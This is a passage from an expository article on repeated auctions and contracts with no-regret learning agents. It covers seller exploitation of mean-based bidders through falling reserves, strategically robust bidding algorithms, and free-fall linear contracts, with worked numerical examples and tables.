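Suppose, then, that the buyer never bids above its value. In the example, the seller can run a pay-your-bid auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, and allow bids of 0, 1/4 and 1/2. It sets the reserve at 1/2 for the first 400 rounds and lowers it to 1/4 for the remaining 800.

- With a value of 1/4, the buyer can win only in the last 800 rounds. It pays 1/4 each time, and since this value comes up half the time, the seller collects 100.
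- With a value of 1/2, the buyer bids 1/2 for 400 rounds and gains nothing. It switches to 1/4 as soon as that bid wins. The seller collects 50 before the switch and 50 after it.
- With a value of 1, a bid of 1/2 earns 1/2 per round from the start and reaches 600 by the end. A bid of 1/4 earns 3/4 per round but starts 400 rounds late, and it also reaches 600 only at the end. The buyer bids 1/2 throughout and the seller collects 150.

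The seller earns 350 in total, more than the 300 from the fixed price but less than the 400 from the unnatural auction. (In the second case, the bids of 1/2 and 0 are tied during the first 400 rounds. The seller can break the tie by charging slightly less than the bid.) The buyer keeps 200, more than it would have kept at a fixed price of 1/2.

A buyer that understood the schedule would not accept these terms. The learning buyer wins whenever its value is 1/2 or 1, but pays an average of 1/3 at the lower value and 1/2 at the higher. When its value is 1, it would do better to bid as if the value were 1/2.

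The best plan against a buyer that never overbids is the solution of a linear program. Let qᵢ be the probability of value vᵢ, xᵢ the share of rounds with that value in which the buyer wins, and uᵢ its average gain in those rounds. The seller chooses x and u to maximise

Σᵢ qᵢ (vᵢxᵢ − uᵢ)

subject to uᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − vⱼ)xⱼ for every vⱼ below vᵢ, with uᵢ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1.

The main constraint holds because the buyer has no regret. A buyer with value vᵢ could have bid vⱼ in every round. That buyer would never have paid more than vⱼ, and would have won at least a fraction xⱼ of the time, because a buyer with value vⱼ never bids more than vⱼ. The buyer must therefore gain at least (vᵢ − vⱼ)xⱼ. This argument applies to every no-regret buyer that doesn't overbid, so the seller can't earn more from any of them than the program's solution, up to o(T).

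A mechanism that gives the buyer no reason to misstate its value must satisfy a stricter condition, uᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − vⱼ)xⱼ + uⱼ. The extra uⱼ appears because a rational buyer with value vᵢ could copy everything it would do with value vⱼ, including the switch to a lower bid. A no-regret buyer compares its results only with those of fixed bids, so the seller faces a weaker condition and earns more.

Against a mean-based buyer, the seller can reach the solution by accepting the bid vᵢ only in the last xᵢT rounds and charging slightly less than vᵢ. Since xᵢ rises with the value, the reserve falls over time. In the example, the solution is x = 2/3, 1 and 1, which earns 7/24 per round, so the plan that earned 350 is the best possible.

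This revenue can be arbitrarily many times the fixed-price revenue, although the ratio grows very slowly as the range of values widens. Suppose the values run from 1 to H (dividing by H rescales them to at most 1), and the probability that the value is at least p is 1/p. Every fixed price in that range then earns 1. The welfare is 1 + ln H, while the revenue from falling reserves grows only like ln ln H, so the revenue becomes a smaller share of the welfare as H grows. For H equal to a million, the welfare is about 14.8, and the proof by Braverman and colleagues limits the revenue to about 3.7.

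The result also depends on the rule that higher bids can't reduce the chance of winning. Braverman and colleagues show that without this rule, the seller can again take almost all of the welfare from a mean-based buyer that never overbids.

### A buyer that compares its values

In the two-bid example, the buyer had learned to stop bidding 1 when the item was worth 1/4, but it didn't use what it had learned when the item was worth 1/2. If it had bid the same way at both values from round 801 on, following its behaviour at the lower value, the seller would have earned 300, exactly the fixed-price revenue.

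Braverman and colleagues build an algorithm that learns to do this. The copy for each value can choose an ordinary bid or, for any lower value w, the option "bid as if the value were w". If it picks the second kind of option, the copy for w either supplies the bid or passes the choice to the copy for a still lower value. Only the copy that made the first choice then updates its record. The construction resembles the Blum–Mansour algorithm for low swap regret, but it compares values instead of actions.

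A buyer with no regret about these extra options does at least as well at each value as it would by imitating any lower value. This restores the missing uⱼ to the constraint. The seller's average revenue then can't exceed that of a one-round mechanism in which the buyer has no reason to understate its value, and Myerson's theorem limits this revenue to that of the best fixed price. So even a seller that adapts its plan during the game can earn at most o(T) more than it would by posting the Myerson price in every round.

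### Several learning buyers

This protection extends to several buyers if a small change to the algorithm lets each copy imitate higher values as well as lower ones. If every buyer uses this version, the seller's best plan is to run Myerson's optimal auction in every round.

Full extraction is also possible with several buyers, but it is harder. The welfare is the expected highest value among the buyers, so the seller must give the item to the buyer who values it most and still charge that buyer their full value. With one buyer, the seller could give the item away for long periods without having to work out who valued it most. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, solve this for mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution.

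Their seller divides the game into long phases. In each phase, every possible value has its own target bid, which the seller treats as a report of that value. In the first half, the seller runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest report. Honest reports are best in such an auction, so each target bid builds up the best record for its value. In the second half, the seller adds a surcharge that uses up almost all of the gain from the first half, then moves every value to a new target bid for the next phase. A few phases at the start only prepare the buyers' records. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues call the auction "fairly impractical" and present it as a benchmark.

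They find that the single-buyer analysis does not extend to multiple buyers that never overbid. Two natural versions of the linear program allow outcomes that no auction can achieve, and pay-your-bid auctions with falling reserves are not always optimal. The set of achievable outcomes isn't convex, which means an average of two achievable outcomes may not be achievable. The feasible set of a linear program is always convex, so no linear program in the same variables can describe the problem exactly.

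Both papers are motivated by a finding by Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos that most bidding on Microsoft's search engine Bing is consistent with low regret, for some value per click that one can estimate from the bids. But as Cai, Weinberg and colleagues note, that finding doesn't identify the bidders' algorithms. It supports the assumption of no regret, but not the stronger assumption that buyers are mean-based. The seller's extra revenue depends on that stronger assumption.

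### First-price auctions

Online display advertising has largely moved from second-price to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. Advertisers now need software to decide how far below their value to bid. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, point out that nearly all the bidding algorithms researchers had recently proposed are mean-based, so a seller can exploit them by lowering its reserve price over time.

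In their example, the buyer's value is at least x with probability 1/(8x), for x from 1/8 to almost 1, and the possible bids are 0, 1/8 and 1/4. The best fixed price earns 1/8 per round. The seller instead sets a reserve of 1/4 for the first half of the game and 1/8 for the second. A mean-based buyer with a value of at least 1/2 keeps bidding 1/4 to the end, because that bid would have earned the most over the rounds so far. Over T rounds, the seller earns at least T/64 more than with the best fixed price, or at least 15,625 more over a million rounds.

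The same paper shows that this plan gains the seller little against a buyer that uses online gradient ascent. This algorithm adjusts the whole bidding strategy at once instead of learning separately for each value. It describes the strategy by giving, for each positive bid, the probability of bidding at least that much. After each auction it moves these probabilities a small step in the direction that would have raised the buyer's expected gain. When the reserve in the example drops to 1/8, the probability of bidding 1/4 falls steadily from 1/2 and reaches zero after about 4,000 of the million rounds. If the buyer knows the distribution of its own values, the seller's revenue exceeds the fixed-price total by at most √(2KT), or 2,000 in this example, where K is the number of positive bids.

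Kumar and colleagues attributed this robustness to how the algorithm handles steps that lead to impossible probabilities. Gradient ascent corrects the probabilities after each step. The closely related FTRL algorithm with a squared penalty adds up all past steps and corrects only the result, so it retains more of the distant past. Two later papers show that this difference is not essential. The algorithm is robust because it learns about the strategy as a whole, through the slopes of the buyer's expected gain.

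To see why, suppose the only positive bid is b, and the buyer bids b whenever its value is above a threshold w, which happens with probability p. The slope is the rate at which the buyer's expected gain changes as p rises.

- If the reserve is b, a small increase in p adds purchases at a value of w, so the slope is w − b. The revenue is bp, which equals wp − p · slope.
- If the reserve is 0, a bid of 0 would also have won, so the slope is −b. The revenue is again bp, which now equals −p · slope.

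A fixed price of w would earn wp, so wp is at most the Myerson revenue M. In both cases the seller's revenue exceeds M by at most −p · slope. Summed over all rounds, this bound is the regret of an algorithm that treats the slopes as its payoffs, measured against always bidding 0. If that regret is o(T), so is the seller's excess revenue.

In *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove this for any number of bids. They call the quantity linearized regret. It is never smaller than ordinary regret, because the buyer's expected gain is a concave function of the probabilities. Low ordinary regret does not give the buyer the same protection. In a case they construct with falling reserves, the buyer does better than every fixed strategy by an amount that grows in proportion to T, but the seller still earns more than M per round.

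Even multiplicative weights, the standard example of an exploitable algorithm, becomes robust when the buyer runs it on these slopes. With many bids, its guarantee is also better than that of gradient ascent, because the bound on excess revenue grows with √(ln K) rather than √K, where K is the number of bids. For 100 bids, that is about 2.1 rather than 10. The buyer doesn't need to know the distribution of its values in advance. It can estimate the distribution from the values it has seen, if it shades the estimate downwards so that the estimated Myerson revenue doesn't exceed the true one.

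Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, independently reached the single-buyer result and extended it to several bidders. If all the bidders learn from slopes, the seller can earn at most o(T) more than Myerson's optimal auction would. This holds even if the seller changes the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bidder who bids 0 pays nothing.

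These algorithms rely on the structure of an auction, so they do not need the low swap regret that protects an agent in every game. However, they guarantee only a limit on the seller's revenue. Zhao does not claim to rule out manipulation in general, and cites a 2024 result by Rubinstein and Zhao that manipulation is also possible in first-price auctions between two bidders. Cai, Luo and colleagues leave open whether learning from slopes would protect agents in other economic settings.

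## A contract that pays first and then stops paying

In the auctions, a seller exploited a mean-based buyer by giving items away first and charging for them later. An employer can similarly exploit a mean-based worker by paying well for a while and then stopping, because the worker keeps working for a long time afterward. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that when a job can only succeed or fail, the principal's best plan has this form. The plan changes the offer only once, so it is far simpler than the auction in which the seller takes almost all the welfare. In some cases it also leaves the worker better off.

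### Paying a share of the reward

In each round the agent picks one of n actions. Action i costs the agent cᵢ and brings the principal an expected reward of Rᵢ. Actions with higher numbers cost more and bring a higher expected reward, and the first costs nothing.

A linear contract gives the agent a fixed share α of the reward. From action i, the agent then expects αRᵢ − cᵢ and the principal expects (1 − α)Rᵢ. If the only outcomes are success and a worthless failure, any contract that pays only for success is linear. Paying for failure too would cost the principal money and weaken the agent's reason to work.

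Payments to the agent can't be negative, a condition called limited liability. Without this condition, the principal could sell the project to the agent for a fixed fee, hand over the whole reward, and leave the agent to choose the action with the highest welfare (reward minus cost).

The agent is indifferent between actions i − 1 and i at the share

bᵢ = (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) / (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁),

which is the extra cost divided by the extra reward. These shares, the breakpoints, rise with i once we leave out any action that is never the agent's unique best choice. Between bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ the agent prefers action i. A principal that wants action i in a single round should therefore offer bᵢ, or a hair more, since a larger share would buy the same work at a higher price.

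The main example of Guruganesh and colleagues has three actions, and success is worth 1.

| Action | Cost | Chance of success | Agent's payoff at share α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1/6 | 1/2 | α/2 − 1/6 |
| High effort | 1/2 | 1 | α − 1/2 |

The breakpoints are 1/3 and 2/3. At a share of 1/3 the agent makes a moderate effort, and the principal keeps two thirds of a reward that arrives half the time. At 2/3 the agent makes a high effort, and the principal keeps one third of a reward that always arrives. Either way the principal earns 1/3 per round, and no static contract earns more. The agent gets nothing in the first case and 1/6 per round in the second.

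### Working without pay

Suppose the game lasts 1,200 rounds. The principal offers a share just above 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing for the last 600. The table shows what each action would have earned the agent in total, ignoring the tiny amount above 2/3 that breaks the tie in favour of high effort.

| After round | Idle | Moderate effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
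| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

During the first half, high effort has the best record by a small margin, so the agent chooses it. When the pay stops, high effort loses 1/2 per round and moderate effort loses only 1/6, so the agent switches to moderate effort almost at once. It doesn't move on to idling, because moderate effort built up a record of 100 while the principal was paying, and at a loss of 1/6 per round that takes 600 rounds to use up.

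The principal earns 1/3 per round in the first half. In the second half it earns 1/2 per round, because the agent's moderate effort succeeds half the time and the principal no longer pays for it. The principal's total is 200 + 300 = 500, or 5/12 per round, which is a quarter more than the 400 from the best static contract. The agent earns 100 in the first half and loses 100 in the second, so it ends with about zero.

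Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract because the agent falls through its actions once the pay stops. In hindsight no single action would have earned the agent more than zero, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is 100, because it would have saved 1/6 in each unpaid round of moderate effort by idling instead. The principal gains because moderate effort is available. With only idling and high effort available, the agent would have stopped working as soon as the average share dropped below what high effort requires.

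The average share that the principal has offered so far, ᾱ, is enough to predict the agent's action. After t rounds, the total for action i is t(ᾱRᵢ − cᵢ), so the action with the best record is the best response to ᾱ. In the example, ᾱ stays at 2/3 until round 600 and then declines, reaching 1/3 only at round 1,200. The agent responds to this average even when the current offer is zero.

The principal therefore doesn't have to offer exactly 2/3 in the first phase. It could give the agent the whole reward for 400 rounds and then nothing. The average offer would still be 2/3 at round 600 and 1/3 at round 1,200. The principal would earn nothing for the first 400 rounds, 200 from the next 200 rounds of unpaid high effort, and then 300 as before, for the same total of 500.

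Against a real algorithm, the more generous start is safer because high effort builds up a clear lead. In one example, the agent uses multiplicative weights for a million rounds, with the learning rate from the first section. A principal that offers a share of 0.68 for about 490,000 rounds and then nothing earns about 399,000. A principal that offers the whole reward for the first third of the game and then nothing earns about 414,700, close to the ideal 416,667. The best static contract would earn about 333,000.

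Outcomes are random, so the agent also has to learn how often each action succeeds. Guruganesh and colleagues show that this extra learning makes no difference in the limit of a long game, under either full or bandit feedback.

### Why one switch is enough

The principal could instead lower the share gradually, raise it again halfway through, or pay a little during the fall to slow it down. Neither these nor any other plan of linear contracts earns more than the best free-fall contract. The proof starts with an arbitrary plan of linear contracts and changes it step by step, never reducing the principal's payoff, until it becomes a free-fall contract.

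A plan is a list of segments. In each segment, the principal offers a constant share and the agent plays a constant action, which must be a best response to the average share ᾱ throughout the segment. The breakpoints divide the line from 0 to 1 into one interval for each action, and the plan moves ᾱ along that line.

Where two segments meet, the actions on both segments must be best responses to the same ᾱ. At most two actions tie at any breakpoint, and they are neighbours, so the agent can only move up or down by one action at a time.

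The principal can merge consecutive segments with the same action, as in the games with payoff tables, by replacing their shares with the average weighted by time. This turns one version of the example, which gives away the whole reward for 400 rounds and then nothing for 200, into the other, which gives away 2/3 of the reward for all 600 rounds.

If ᾱ sits on a breakpoint for a whole segment, the agent is indifferent between two actions, i and i + 1. The principal prefers the more productive one, which earns it an extra

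(1 − α)(Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ)

per round, and it can obtain that action by adding an arbitrarily small amount to the share. This gain can't be negative as long as α is at most 1. Guruganesh and colleagues check separately that shares above 1 never help the principal.

These rules imply that the agent's actions only descend. Suppose that after merging, some plan contains an upward move, and take the first one, from action j to action j + 1. There are two cases.

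- If the segment with action j opens the game, ᾱ equals the offered share throughout that segment. It must be at the breakpoint when the agent moves up, so it was there all along.
- If the segment comes later, the agent was playing j + 1 just before it, since earlier moves only went down. The average was then at the same breakpoint at the beginning and the end of the segment, and with a constant share it can't have left in between.

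In both cases the agent was indifferent throughout the segment. The principal does at least as well if the agent plays j + 1 there, which merges the segment with its neighbour. This removes the upward move and leaves the plan with fewer segments, so the procedure eventually ends.

The remaining plan descends but may still pay something on the way down. If the principal pays in any segment after the first, let α be the share and i the action in the last such segment. The agent has just come down from action i + 1, so the segment begins at the breakpoint b between the two actions. Split the segment into two parts, so that the principal offers b for a fraction α/b of its length and nothing for the rest. The total payment is the same. But during the first part ᾱ stays at b, where the agent is indifferent between the two actions, so the principal can have the more productive one, i + 1. That part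 then merges with the segment before it. Repeating this removes all pay after the first segment.

Suppose the principal in the example offers 2/3 for 400 rounds and then 1/6 for 800. The average share still ends at 1/3, and the principal earns 133 + 333 = 467. Replacing the offer of 1/6 with 2/3 for 200 rounds and then nothing for 600 leaves the cost per success unchanged. But in those 200 rounds the agent makes a high effort instead of a moderate one, which is worth an extra 1/6 per round to the principal. This raises the total by 33, to the 500 of the free-fall contract.

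The principal can pay to hold the agent at its current action, and it should do so while that action is the most productive one in the plan. Holding the agent at a lower action later uses up the same average share and yields less.

The proof describes an idealised game in which the agent always follows the best record. Guruganesh and colleagues carry the result over to real mean-based algorithms, with the same kind of guarantee that Deng and colleagues proved for payoff tables. Their upper limit on what a principal can be sure of earning also covers adaptive principals. (With bandit feedback, it does not cover principals that both adapt and randomise.)

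### Finding the best switch

The principal still has to decide how much to pay at first and when to stop. By the merging rule, it can start at a breakpoint bᵢ. Paying more and then falling back through the same action would give the same result.

The contract should also end at a breakpoint. Suppose the agent is playing action k unpaid, and the principal has earned an average of m per round so far. Each further round of action k earns the principal Rₖ. If Rₖ is more than m, continuing raises the average until the agent leaves action k. If Rₖ is less than m, the principal would have done better to end the game as soon as the agent reached action k. Although the game's length is fixed, the principal can get the same result by stretching the earlier segments to fill the time, because the agent's choices depend only on proportions.

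A starting breakpoint bᵢ and a final one bⱼ determine everything else. The paid phase takes up a fraction bⱼ/bᵢ of the game, since the average share has to end at bⱼ. The agent leaves action k when the average falls to bₖ, which happens at the fraction bⱼ/bₖ. The principal's payoff per round is therefore

(bⱼ/bᵢ)(1 − bᵢ)Rᵢ + Σₖ (bⱼ/bₖ − bⱼ/bₖ₊₁)Rₖ,

where k runs from j to i − 1. With i = j there is no fall, and the formula gives the payoff of a static contract. A computer can evaluate every pair and keep the best. There are n(n − 1)/2 of them, which is 3 for the example and 4,950 for a hundred actions. In the example, the two static contracts earn 1/3 and the remaining pair earns 5/12, so the plan above is optimal.

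The same method applies to the contract problem of Dütting and colleagues in the first section. The three efforts there bring average rewards of 0, 4 and 6 at costs of 0, 1 and 2. The breakpoints are 1/4 and 1/2, and each earns the principal 3 per round as a static contract. A share of 1/2 for half the game followed by nothing earns an average of 3/2 + 4/2 = 3.5 per round. The best one-shot contract of any kind also earns 3.5, but it leaves the agent 1/2 per round, compared with nothing under the free fall. The job has more than two possible outcomes, so a plan that isn't linear might do better.

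A general game has no such shortcut, because the principal has to steer a separate running total for each of the agent's actions. Linear contracts are a special case. A share of α has the same expected payoffs as a lottery that gives the agent the whole reward with probability α and nothing otherwise, so the principal in effect mixes two actions. All the totals then depend on a single average, and the best path visits each region at most once. This agrees with the first case of Deng and colleagues' conjecture about optimal plans. The calculation assumes that the principal knows when the game will end.

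### What the agent gets

The idealised agent's total payoff always equals the highest of the running totals. Within a segment it plays the leading action and earns what that action earns, and when it switches, the two totals are tied. After T rounds it therefore has

T × maxᵢ (ᾱRᵢ − cᵢ),

exactly what it would have had if the principal had offered the average share ᾱ in every round. So the agent gains from a free-fall contract if the average share ends above the share that the principal would otherwise have offered, and it loses if the average ends below.

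In the three-action example, the average ends at 1/3. The table compares the totals over 1,200 rounds.

| Contract | Principal | Agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 throughout | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 2/3 throughout | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 2/3 for 600 rounds, then nothing | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The two static contracts are equally good for the principal, and the free fall gives the principal 100 more than either. The agent gets 200 less than under a steady 2/3, so their combined payoff falls by 100, but the agent is no worse off than under a steady 1/3.

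A tiny change in the cost of high effort determines which static contract the free fall should be compared with. Guruganesh and colleagues raise the cost slightly, which makes the share of 1/3 the only best static contract, and the free fall then raises the sum by a factor of 5/4. If the cost is slightly lower instead, the best static contract pays about 2/3, and switching to the free fall takes away all of the agent's payoff.

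For the variant with the higher cost, both the first version of the paper and the published NeurIPS version have the principal stop paying at round 2T/3. That doesn't fit the stated payoffs of 5/12 per round for the principal and zero for the agent. If the principal pays 2/3 for two thirds of the game, the average share ends at 4/9, the principal earns 2/9 + 1/6 = 7/18 (about 0.39) per round, and the agent keeps 1/18. For the average to end at 1/3, the principal has to stop paying at T/2, as in the original example, which gives the stated payoffs.

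### When both sides gain

The agent does strictly better only if it is worthwhile for the principal to stop the fall early, while the average share is still high. Guruganesh and colleagues construct problems with many actions in which this happens. Dütting and colleagues describe a closely related family, which has rewards of 2ⁱ⁻¹ and costs of 2ⁱ⁻¹ − (i + 1)/2 when its parameter is one half.

| Action | Reward | Cost | Breakpoint | Principal's payoff there | Agent's payoff there |
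|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.5 | 7/8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 512 | 506.5 | 511/512 | 1 | 4.5 |

Each action has twice the reward of the one before, but costs rise almost as fast, so welfare grows by only 1/2 per action. To get a more productive action, the principal has to give the agent a larger share of the reward. The two effects cancel exactly, so the principal earns 1 at every breakpoint. If the reward of action 2 is then raised very slightly, the best static contract gives the agent a share of about 1/2, and the principal earns 1 and the agent 1/2.

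(The family that Guruganesh and colleagues print starts with a reward of 2 for the action that costs nothing. A principal that paid nothing would then already earn 2, more than from the static contract they use as the benchmark. The version in the table avoids the problem and has the same structure.)

With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, the best free-fall contract gives the agent 511/512 of the reward for about 751 rounds and then nothing. While the contract pays, the agent plays action 10 and the principal earns 1 per round. After payment stops, the agent switches to action 9 for about a round and a half, then to action 8, and so on down to action 3, which it plays for the last 143 rounds. Each of these later actions lasts at least twice as long as the one before it and brings half as much reward per round, so each adds between about 375 and 570 to the principal's total.

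The fall stops at action 3 because the principal averages 3.73 per round by then, and action 2 would bring only 2. The average share ends at 3/4 rather than 1/2. The agent therefore gets 1 per round, twice what the static contract gives it.

With more actions the gains are larger. The table gives payoffs per round.

| Number of actions | Last action played | Principal | Agent | Highest possible welfare |
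|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3.73 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 7 | 46.8 | 3 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 495 | 4.5 | 500.5 |

The principal's payoff grows in proportion to n, because each additional action contributes about 1/2 to the fall, while the agent's payoff grows only with the logarithm of n. The principal lets the agent fall until the next action would bring in less than the current average, which is roughly n/2. Since the rewards double from one action to the next, this happens near action log₂ n, and the agent's payoff at the breakpoint of action j is (j − 1)/2. Guruganesh and colleagues prove both rates, so welfare rises by a factor of order n over the best static contract and the agent's payoff by a factor of order log n. With five actions or fewer, the agent gains nothing, because the fall continues to action 2.

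In Dütting and colleagues' family of examples, a static linear contract earns the principal only 1, while a one-shot contract that treats each outcome separately can capture almost all of the welfare. A free-fall contract recovers most of that difference and is still linear in every round.

The result is about very long games, as the games in this family have to be. With ten actions, the agent's payoff in a round can be anywhere from −506.5 to 5.5. For the standard guarantee of multiplicative weights to bring regret below 0.1 per round, the game would need about 240 million rounds. With a hundred actions, the highest reward is 2⁹⁹, and no real relationship could last long enough. The agent's gain is also small next to the principal's, and it depends on the choice of static contract. If a tiny change favoured action 10 instead of action 2, the ten-action agent would fall from 4.5 per round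 to 1. But Guruganesh and colleagues show that mutual gain survives small independent changes to the rewards and costs.

A no-swap-regret agent would earn less in these problems. It would stop doing unpaid work almost as soon as the pay stopped, so the principal could not recover the cost of a generous start. The principal could then do no better than offering the static share of 1/2 in every round. With a hundred actions, the agent would earn 1/2 per round instead of 3, and the principal would earn 1 instead of 46.8.

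Guruganesh and colleagues explain this by the difference between two kinds of equilibrium. Low swap regret leads to correlated equilibrium, while ordinary no-regret learning, as Hartline notes, leads only to coarse correlated equilibrium, which requires only that no single fixed action would have done better overall. The agent's play under a free-fall contract meets this weaker condition but not the stronger one, because effort is never a best response when the contract pays nothing. Low swap regret rules out such patterns whether they harm or help the agent, which complicates the agent's choice of algorithm.

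## The same contract with an unknown deadline or more outcomes

The free-fall contract requires the principal to know when the relationship will end and to use linear contracts. These assumptions may not hold for a real employer, and Guruganesh and colleagues relax both. An unknown deadline removes much, but not all, of the principal's advantage over the best static contract. With more than two outcomes, free fall is still the best plan if the principal keeps its payments in fixed proportions, but it may not be if the principal changes those proportions.

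### Ending early or late

In the three-action example, the principal offered a share of 2/3 for 600 rounds and nothing for another 600. The table shows what the principal earns if the relationship ends at some other time. In the last column, the principal offers a share of 1/3 from round 1,201 on. This keeps the average share at 1/3, so the agent continues to make a moderate effort.

| Last round | Best static contract | Free fall | Free fall, then a share of 1/3 |
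|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 600 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 900 | 300 | 350 | 350 |
| 1,200 | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,800 | 600 | 500 | 700 |
| 12,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 4,100 |

If the relationship ends by round 600, the principal has gained nothing from its plan. If it lasts beyond round 1,200 and the principal still pays nothing, the agent idles, and the total profit from the static contract catches up at round 1,500. If the principal instead returns to a share of 1/3, it keeps its lead of 100, but that lead shrinks from 25 per cent of the static profit at round 1,200 to 2.5 per cent at round 12,000.

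The principal would gain nothing by repeating the scheme. To bring the average share back up to 2/3, it would have to give away the whole reward for the next 1,200 rounds, and would earn 400 less than under the static contract. The fall that follows would last 2,400 rounds and bring in an extra 400, which only offsets that loss.

An uncertain deadline also makes a generous start riskier. If the principal gives away the whole reward for the first 400 rounds, it has earned nothing by then, while the static contract would have earned it 133.

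### A stock of goodwill

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that no plan can keep a fixed percentage lead indefinitely. Their proof measures how much unpaid work the agent's record can still support. It uses a graph of the expected reward from the action the agent would choose at each share, and defines ψ(a) as the area under this graph from 0 to the average share a. In the example, the graph is at 0 up to a share of 1/3 and at 1/2 from there to 2/3, so ψ is 0 at an average of 1/3 and 1/6 at an average of 2/3. An average over many rounds moves slowly, so the total unpaid work the record can still support after t rounds is t · ψ(a).

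Suppose the agent plays action i and the principal offers a share α. The principal earns (1 − α)Rᵢ. The best static contract earns at least (1 − bᵢ)Rᵢ, since offering the breakpoint bᵢ in every round is one of the static options. The principal's lead therefore grows by at most (bᵢ − α)Rᵢ in this round. The stock of goodwill changes by

ψ(a) + (α − a)Rᵢ,

where the first term comes from the extra round and the second from the change in the average. When we add the two changes, α cancels out. The sum is at most ψ(a), because the agent plays action i only if a is at least bᵢ. Adding this up over t rounds and dividing by t gives

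lead per round ≤ (average of ψ over the past) − (ψ now).

To be ahead, the principal must have less goodwill now than it has had on average. To stay ahead, it must keep goodwill below an average that is itself falling. Let R* be the static profit per round and ε the advantage the principal wants, so that it must earn at least (1 + ε)R* per round whenever the relationship ends between rounds T and γT. The highest level of ψ compatible with this goal falls by εR* ln γ over that period. Since ψ starts no higher than some maximum ψₘₐₓ and can't be negative, the goal is impossible if

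γ > exp(ψₘₐₓ / (εR*)).

In the example, the exponent is 1/(2ε), so a lead of 10 per cent is impossible once the latest deadline is more than about 148 times the earliest. For a lead of 5 per cent, the threshold is about 22,000 times. A job with more actions can store more goodwill. In the ten-action job from the previous section, ψₘₐₓ is 4.5 and R* is 1, so this bound rules out doubling the static profit only when γ is above 90.

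### What the principal can still gain

For any fixed γ, the principal keeps some advantage in every game where a dynamic contract helps at all. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this advantage is at least of order 1/poly(γ), so it shrinks no faster than the inverse of some power of γ. If there is a profitable free fall that ends at or above the best static share, the principal can complete it by round T, let the average drop to the static share and hold it there, keeping its lead for as long as the relationship lasts. If the free fall starts at the static share, the principal can choose at random between falls of different lengths. The principal earns the static profit until a fall begins, so it loses nothing if it plans for a long relationship that turns out to be short.

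Suppose that in the three-action example the relationship ends between rounds 600 and 1,200. The principal can offer 2/3 for 400 rounds, nothing for the next 400, and 1/3 from then on. By round 600 the principal has earned 233, compared with 200 under the static contract, and by round 1,200 it has earned 467, compared with 400. Its lead over the static contract is at least a sixth at every possible end point. In general, this kind of plan guarantees a lead of 1/(2(1 + γ)), and no deterministic plan does better in this example.

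With γ = 100, that lead is only 0.5 per cent. The principal can do much better by choosing at random when to stop paying. If it draws the stopping round from between T/10 and 100T, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, its expected lead is at least 4.3 per cent at every possible deadline. The upper limit from the goodwill argument is 10.9 per cent. For very large γ, the lead from such a draw is about 0.35/ln γ and the upper limit is 0.5/ln γ, so the exponential bound is of the right order in this example.

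The agent loses only o(T) from not knowing the deadline, whereas the principal loses an amount proportional to T. Guruganesh and colleagues note that the agent can use standard techniques to keep its no-regret guarantee, with regret larger by only a constant factor.

These results concern the worst deadline in a range. A principal that knows how likely each deadline is may do better. A principal that discounts future profits is one example, because it values them as if the relationship had the same small chance of ending after every round. Nobody appears to have worked out the best plan for a discounting principal with a learning agent, but the earlier example gives a lower bound on that plan's profit. If the relationship lasts 1,200 rounds on average, the principal can offer 2/3 for about 832 rounds, nothing for the next 832, and 1/3 after that. Its expected profit is then an eighth higher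 than with the static contract.

### Scaling one contract up and down

When a job has more than two outcomes, the principal can set a separate payment for each. Guruganesh and colleagues first consider a principal who picks one list of payments and then only scales the whole list, for example by halving every payment or cutting them all to zero. They prove that a free fall is still optimal among these plans.

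The job with three levels of effort from the first section shows what this can add. The best one-shot contract there, which pays 3 when the job brings 7, earns the principal 3.5 per round, as does the best linear free fall. But the principal can offer this one-shot contract for two thirds of the game and then pay nothing. The agent makes a high effort while it is paid and a moderate effort afterwards, and the principal earns

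(2/3) × 3.5 + (1/3) × 4 ≈ 3.67

per round. The agent again ends with nothing.

The earlier proof has to change, because a principal that scales an arbitrary contract doesn't always prefer the more expensive of two tied actions. Suppose the scale stays at a breakpoint for a while. The principal could stretch this segment to replace everything before it, or drop it and stretch the earlier segments to fill the time. Either change leaves the average contract the same, so the rest of the plan still works. The original payoff is a weighted average of the two modified plans' payoffs, so at least one of them is as good as the original. Repeating this leaves plans in which the agent's actions only rise or only fall. A rising plan is no better than some static contract, and a falling plan is no better than some free fall.

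### Changing the proportions

If the principal can also change the proportions between payments, free fall may no longer be optimal. Guruganesh and colleagues searched a large collection of contract problems by computer and found the following counterexample. The middle columns give the probability of each outcome.

| Action | Cost | Worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 1.6 | Worth 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
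| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

The best free-fall contract earns the principal at most 0.753 per round, while another dynamic contract earns at least 0.764.

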